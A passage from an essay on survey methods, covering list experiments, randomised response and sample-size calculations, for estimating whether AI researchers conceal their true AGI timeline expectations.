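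### Counting statements instead of admitting to one

Some researchers won't trust a promise of anonymity but may answer honestly if their answer can't reveal their view. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements, and another group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

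For AI company staff, the sensitive statement could be "AGI probably won't arrive before 2040". Suppose that people who see four harmless statements agree with 1.9 on average, and those who also see the sensitive one agree with 2.2. The difference is 0.3, so about 30% of staff privately expect AGI no earlier than 2040. If only 15% of a similar group say so under their own names, about half of the staff with long timelines are hiding their view or staying silent.

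*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a list experiment conducted in Kenya after the 2007 election. The list and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many voters had received money from a politician, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let the money influence their vote, which is presumably more embarrassing to admit.

The protection fails for anyone who accepts every statement, since a count of five out of five reveals that they accept the extra one. Designers therefore include some statements that most people accept and some that few do. The method also assumes that people report their true totals and that the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes a test for such changes, and Blair and colleagues later found that 160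 of the 166 experiments they could check passed it.

Careless answers cause a different error. Someone who picks a number at random will pick, on average, a number 0.5 higher from a list of five statements than from a list of four. If one respondent in ten does this, these answers add five percentage points to the estimate, even if none of those respondents holds the sensitive belief.

*Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to AI models rather than to people. It notes that the technique builds on the logic of randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965.

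### Hiding each answer behind a die

In a common version of randomised response, each person rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls a 1 has to answer "yes", and anyone who rolls a 6 has to answer "no". Everyone else answers truthfully. If p is the share of people who hold the belief, then:

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6)p

Suppose 600 academics do this for the statement that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, and 260 answer yes. About 100 of those 260 will have rolled a 1 and had to answer yes. About 100 others will have rolled a 6 and had to answer no. That leaves about 160 genuine yeses among the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, so p is about 40%.

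The die protects people only partly. A colleague who knew the 40% figure and saw one person's "yes" should raise the probability that this person holds the belief to 77%. Making more answers compulsory would protect people better but make the estimate less precise.

An academic who rolls a 1 may also answer "no" to avoid saying "yes" to something embarrassing, even though the rules require it. If half of the 100 people who rolled a 1 did this, the organisers would count 210 yeses and estimate p at 27.5% instead of 40%. AI researchers probably understand the arithmetic better than most people, which may make them more willing to follow the rules. But they would also quickly notice that a die on their employer's website could record their rolls, so the survey should use a physical die.

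### How many researchers each design needs

Organisers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. If about half of the respondents say yes, the smallest difference that a comparison of named and anonymous answers would usually detect with 500 people per group is:

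2.8 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

In a list experiment, each person's answer is a count, which varies more because it includes all the harmless statements. If the variance of the counts is 1, the result is:

2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points

That is enough to show that some people hold the belief, but not that they hide it. To show that they hide it, the organisers also need people who answer the same question by name. The table assumes that everyone who is invited answers.

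| Comparison | Groups of 500 | Smallest difference usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous yes-or-no answers | 2 | 9 points |
| Named answers and randomised response | 2 | 11 points |
| List experiment alone | 2 | 18 points |
| List experiment and named answers | 3 | 19 points |
| Double list experiment and named answers | 3 | 14 points |

In a double list experiment, everyone sees two different lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. This roughly halves the variance. Blair and colleagues calculate that without such improvements, a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly.

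Converting these percentages into years requires an assumption about how researchers' median dates are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the question asks about the year in the middle, a 9-point difference corresponds to a shift of about 3 years and an 18-point difference to nearly 6. Comparing named and anonymous dates directly would detect a shift of about 2 years, although some very distant dates in real answers would make the comparison less precise. List experiments and the die method described above handle only yes-or-no statements.

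Recruiting enough academics should be feasible. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 participants, and two groups of half that size could detect a difference of 5 percentage points between named and anonymous answers, or 11 points with a list experiment. Some invitees would decline once they learned that their name might be attached to an answer, but many more academics could be invited.

Company researchers are much scarcer. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted for the 2019 survey, 524 completed at least part of it. At that rate, getting 1,000 responses would take about 5,800 invitations. If 400 of the 1,334 employees who answered Anthropic's own poll were researchers, two groups of 200 could detect a difference as small as 14 points between named and anonymous answers, but a list experiment would miss any difference smaller than 28 points. A study of company researchers would therefore need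 several companies to take part, or an unusually high response rate at one.

### How large the effect might be

Blair and colleagues compared each of 264 list experiments from 92 papers with a direct question about the same thing. They found that "sensitivity bias", the error caused by a question's sensitivity, is usually below 10 percentage points. It averaged 12 points where researchers had expected people to exaggerate and, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, 3.5 points where they had expected people to conceal.

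The averages differed a lot by subject. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points and understated vote buying by 8.4. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in answers about racial, religious and sexual prejudice. The result for authoritarian governments is closest to Kuran's own subject, but people who criticise such a government may go to prison, whereas a professor with an unfashionable timeline risks losing a grant or a promotion.

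If naming changed AI researchers' answers by only 5 points, none of the designs in the table would reliably detect it. A comparison of named and anonymous answers would need about 1,600 people per group, and a list experiment alone would need about 6,300. A study with 500 people per group that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that researchers are candid.

However, naming could have a larger effect than these averages suggest, because a direct answer in an ordinary survey goes to an interviewer or onto a form and doesn't appear in print beside the respondent's name and employer for years. The averages are also uncertain because many of the experiments were small. Blair and colleagues judged that in 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list did. They are confident only in ruling out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects.

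A list experiment can still be worth using when the aim is to estimate how many people hold a belief rather than to prove that anyone hides it. By the corrected figures, it is a better choice than a direct question once the bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 participants, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

### What these designs would miss

None of these designs can detect self-deception. Blair and colleagues point out that even a list experiment can't hide an answer from the person giving it. People who want to influence policy may also misstate their timelines however well a survey protects their identity, because anonymous results also get press coverage.

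All three designs compare averages, so distortions in opposite directions can cancel out. Analysts could look at subgroups, such as doctoral students and professors, but a list experiment with 2,000 participants can reliably distinguish two subgroups only if their true shares differ by more than 20 percentage points. Randomly assigning participants to be named or anonymous is better for detecting opposing distortions if the survey asks for dates, because analysts can then compare the spread of the answers as well as their averages.

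Distrust of the organisers could ruin a comparison between company staff's named and anonymous answers. Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises only when respondents have an audience in mind, such as an employer, and believe that it can learn their answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences. A survey run by an employer could easily meet all four conditions even if it promised anonymity.

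*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan by Elon Musk's company xAI to survey employees for their "views and projections" of important developments in AI. An employer could cheaply add an experiment to such a survey, with some staff giving their names and others answering anonymously. But if staff suspected that managers could trace the anonymous forms, both groups would distort their answers in much the same way, and the experiment would find little difference however much they were hiding.

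Outside organisers may win people's trust more easily. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community, only 39 of the 796 people who completed it declined to name their employer. The survey's organisers took this as a sign that people trusted its anonymity, though anyone who distrusted it may never have finished. They also thought employees of small startups needed more reassurance that their employers would not see the data.

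Organisers could measure distrust of employers by randomly assigning staff to send the same anonymous form either to their company or to a university. If those who sent it to the university gave later dates for AGI, that would be good evidence that some staff give earlier dates than they believe when their employer is asking.
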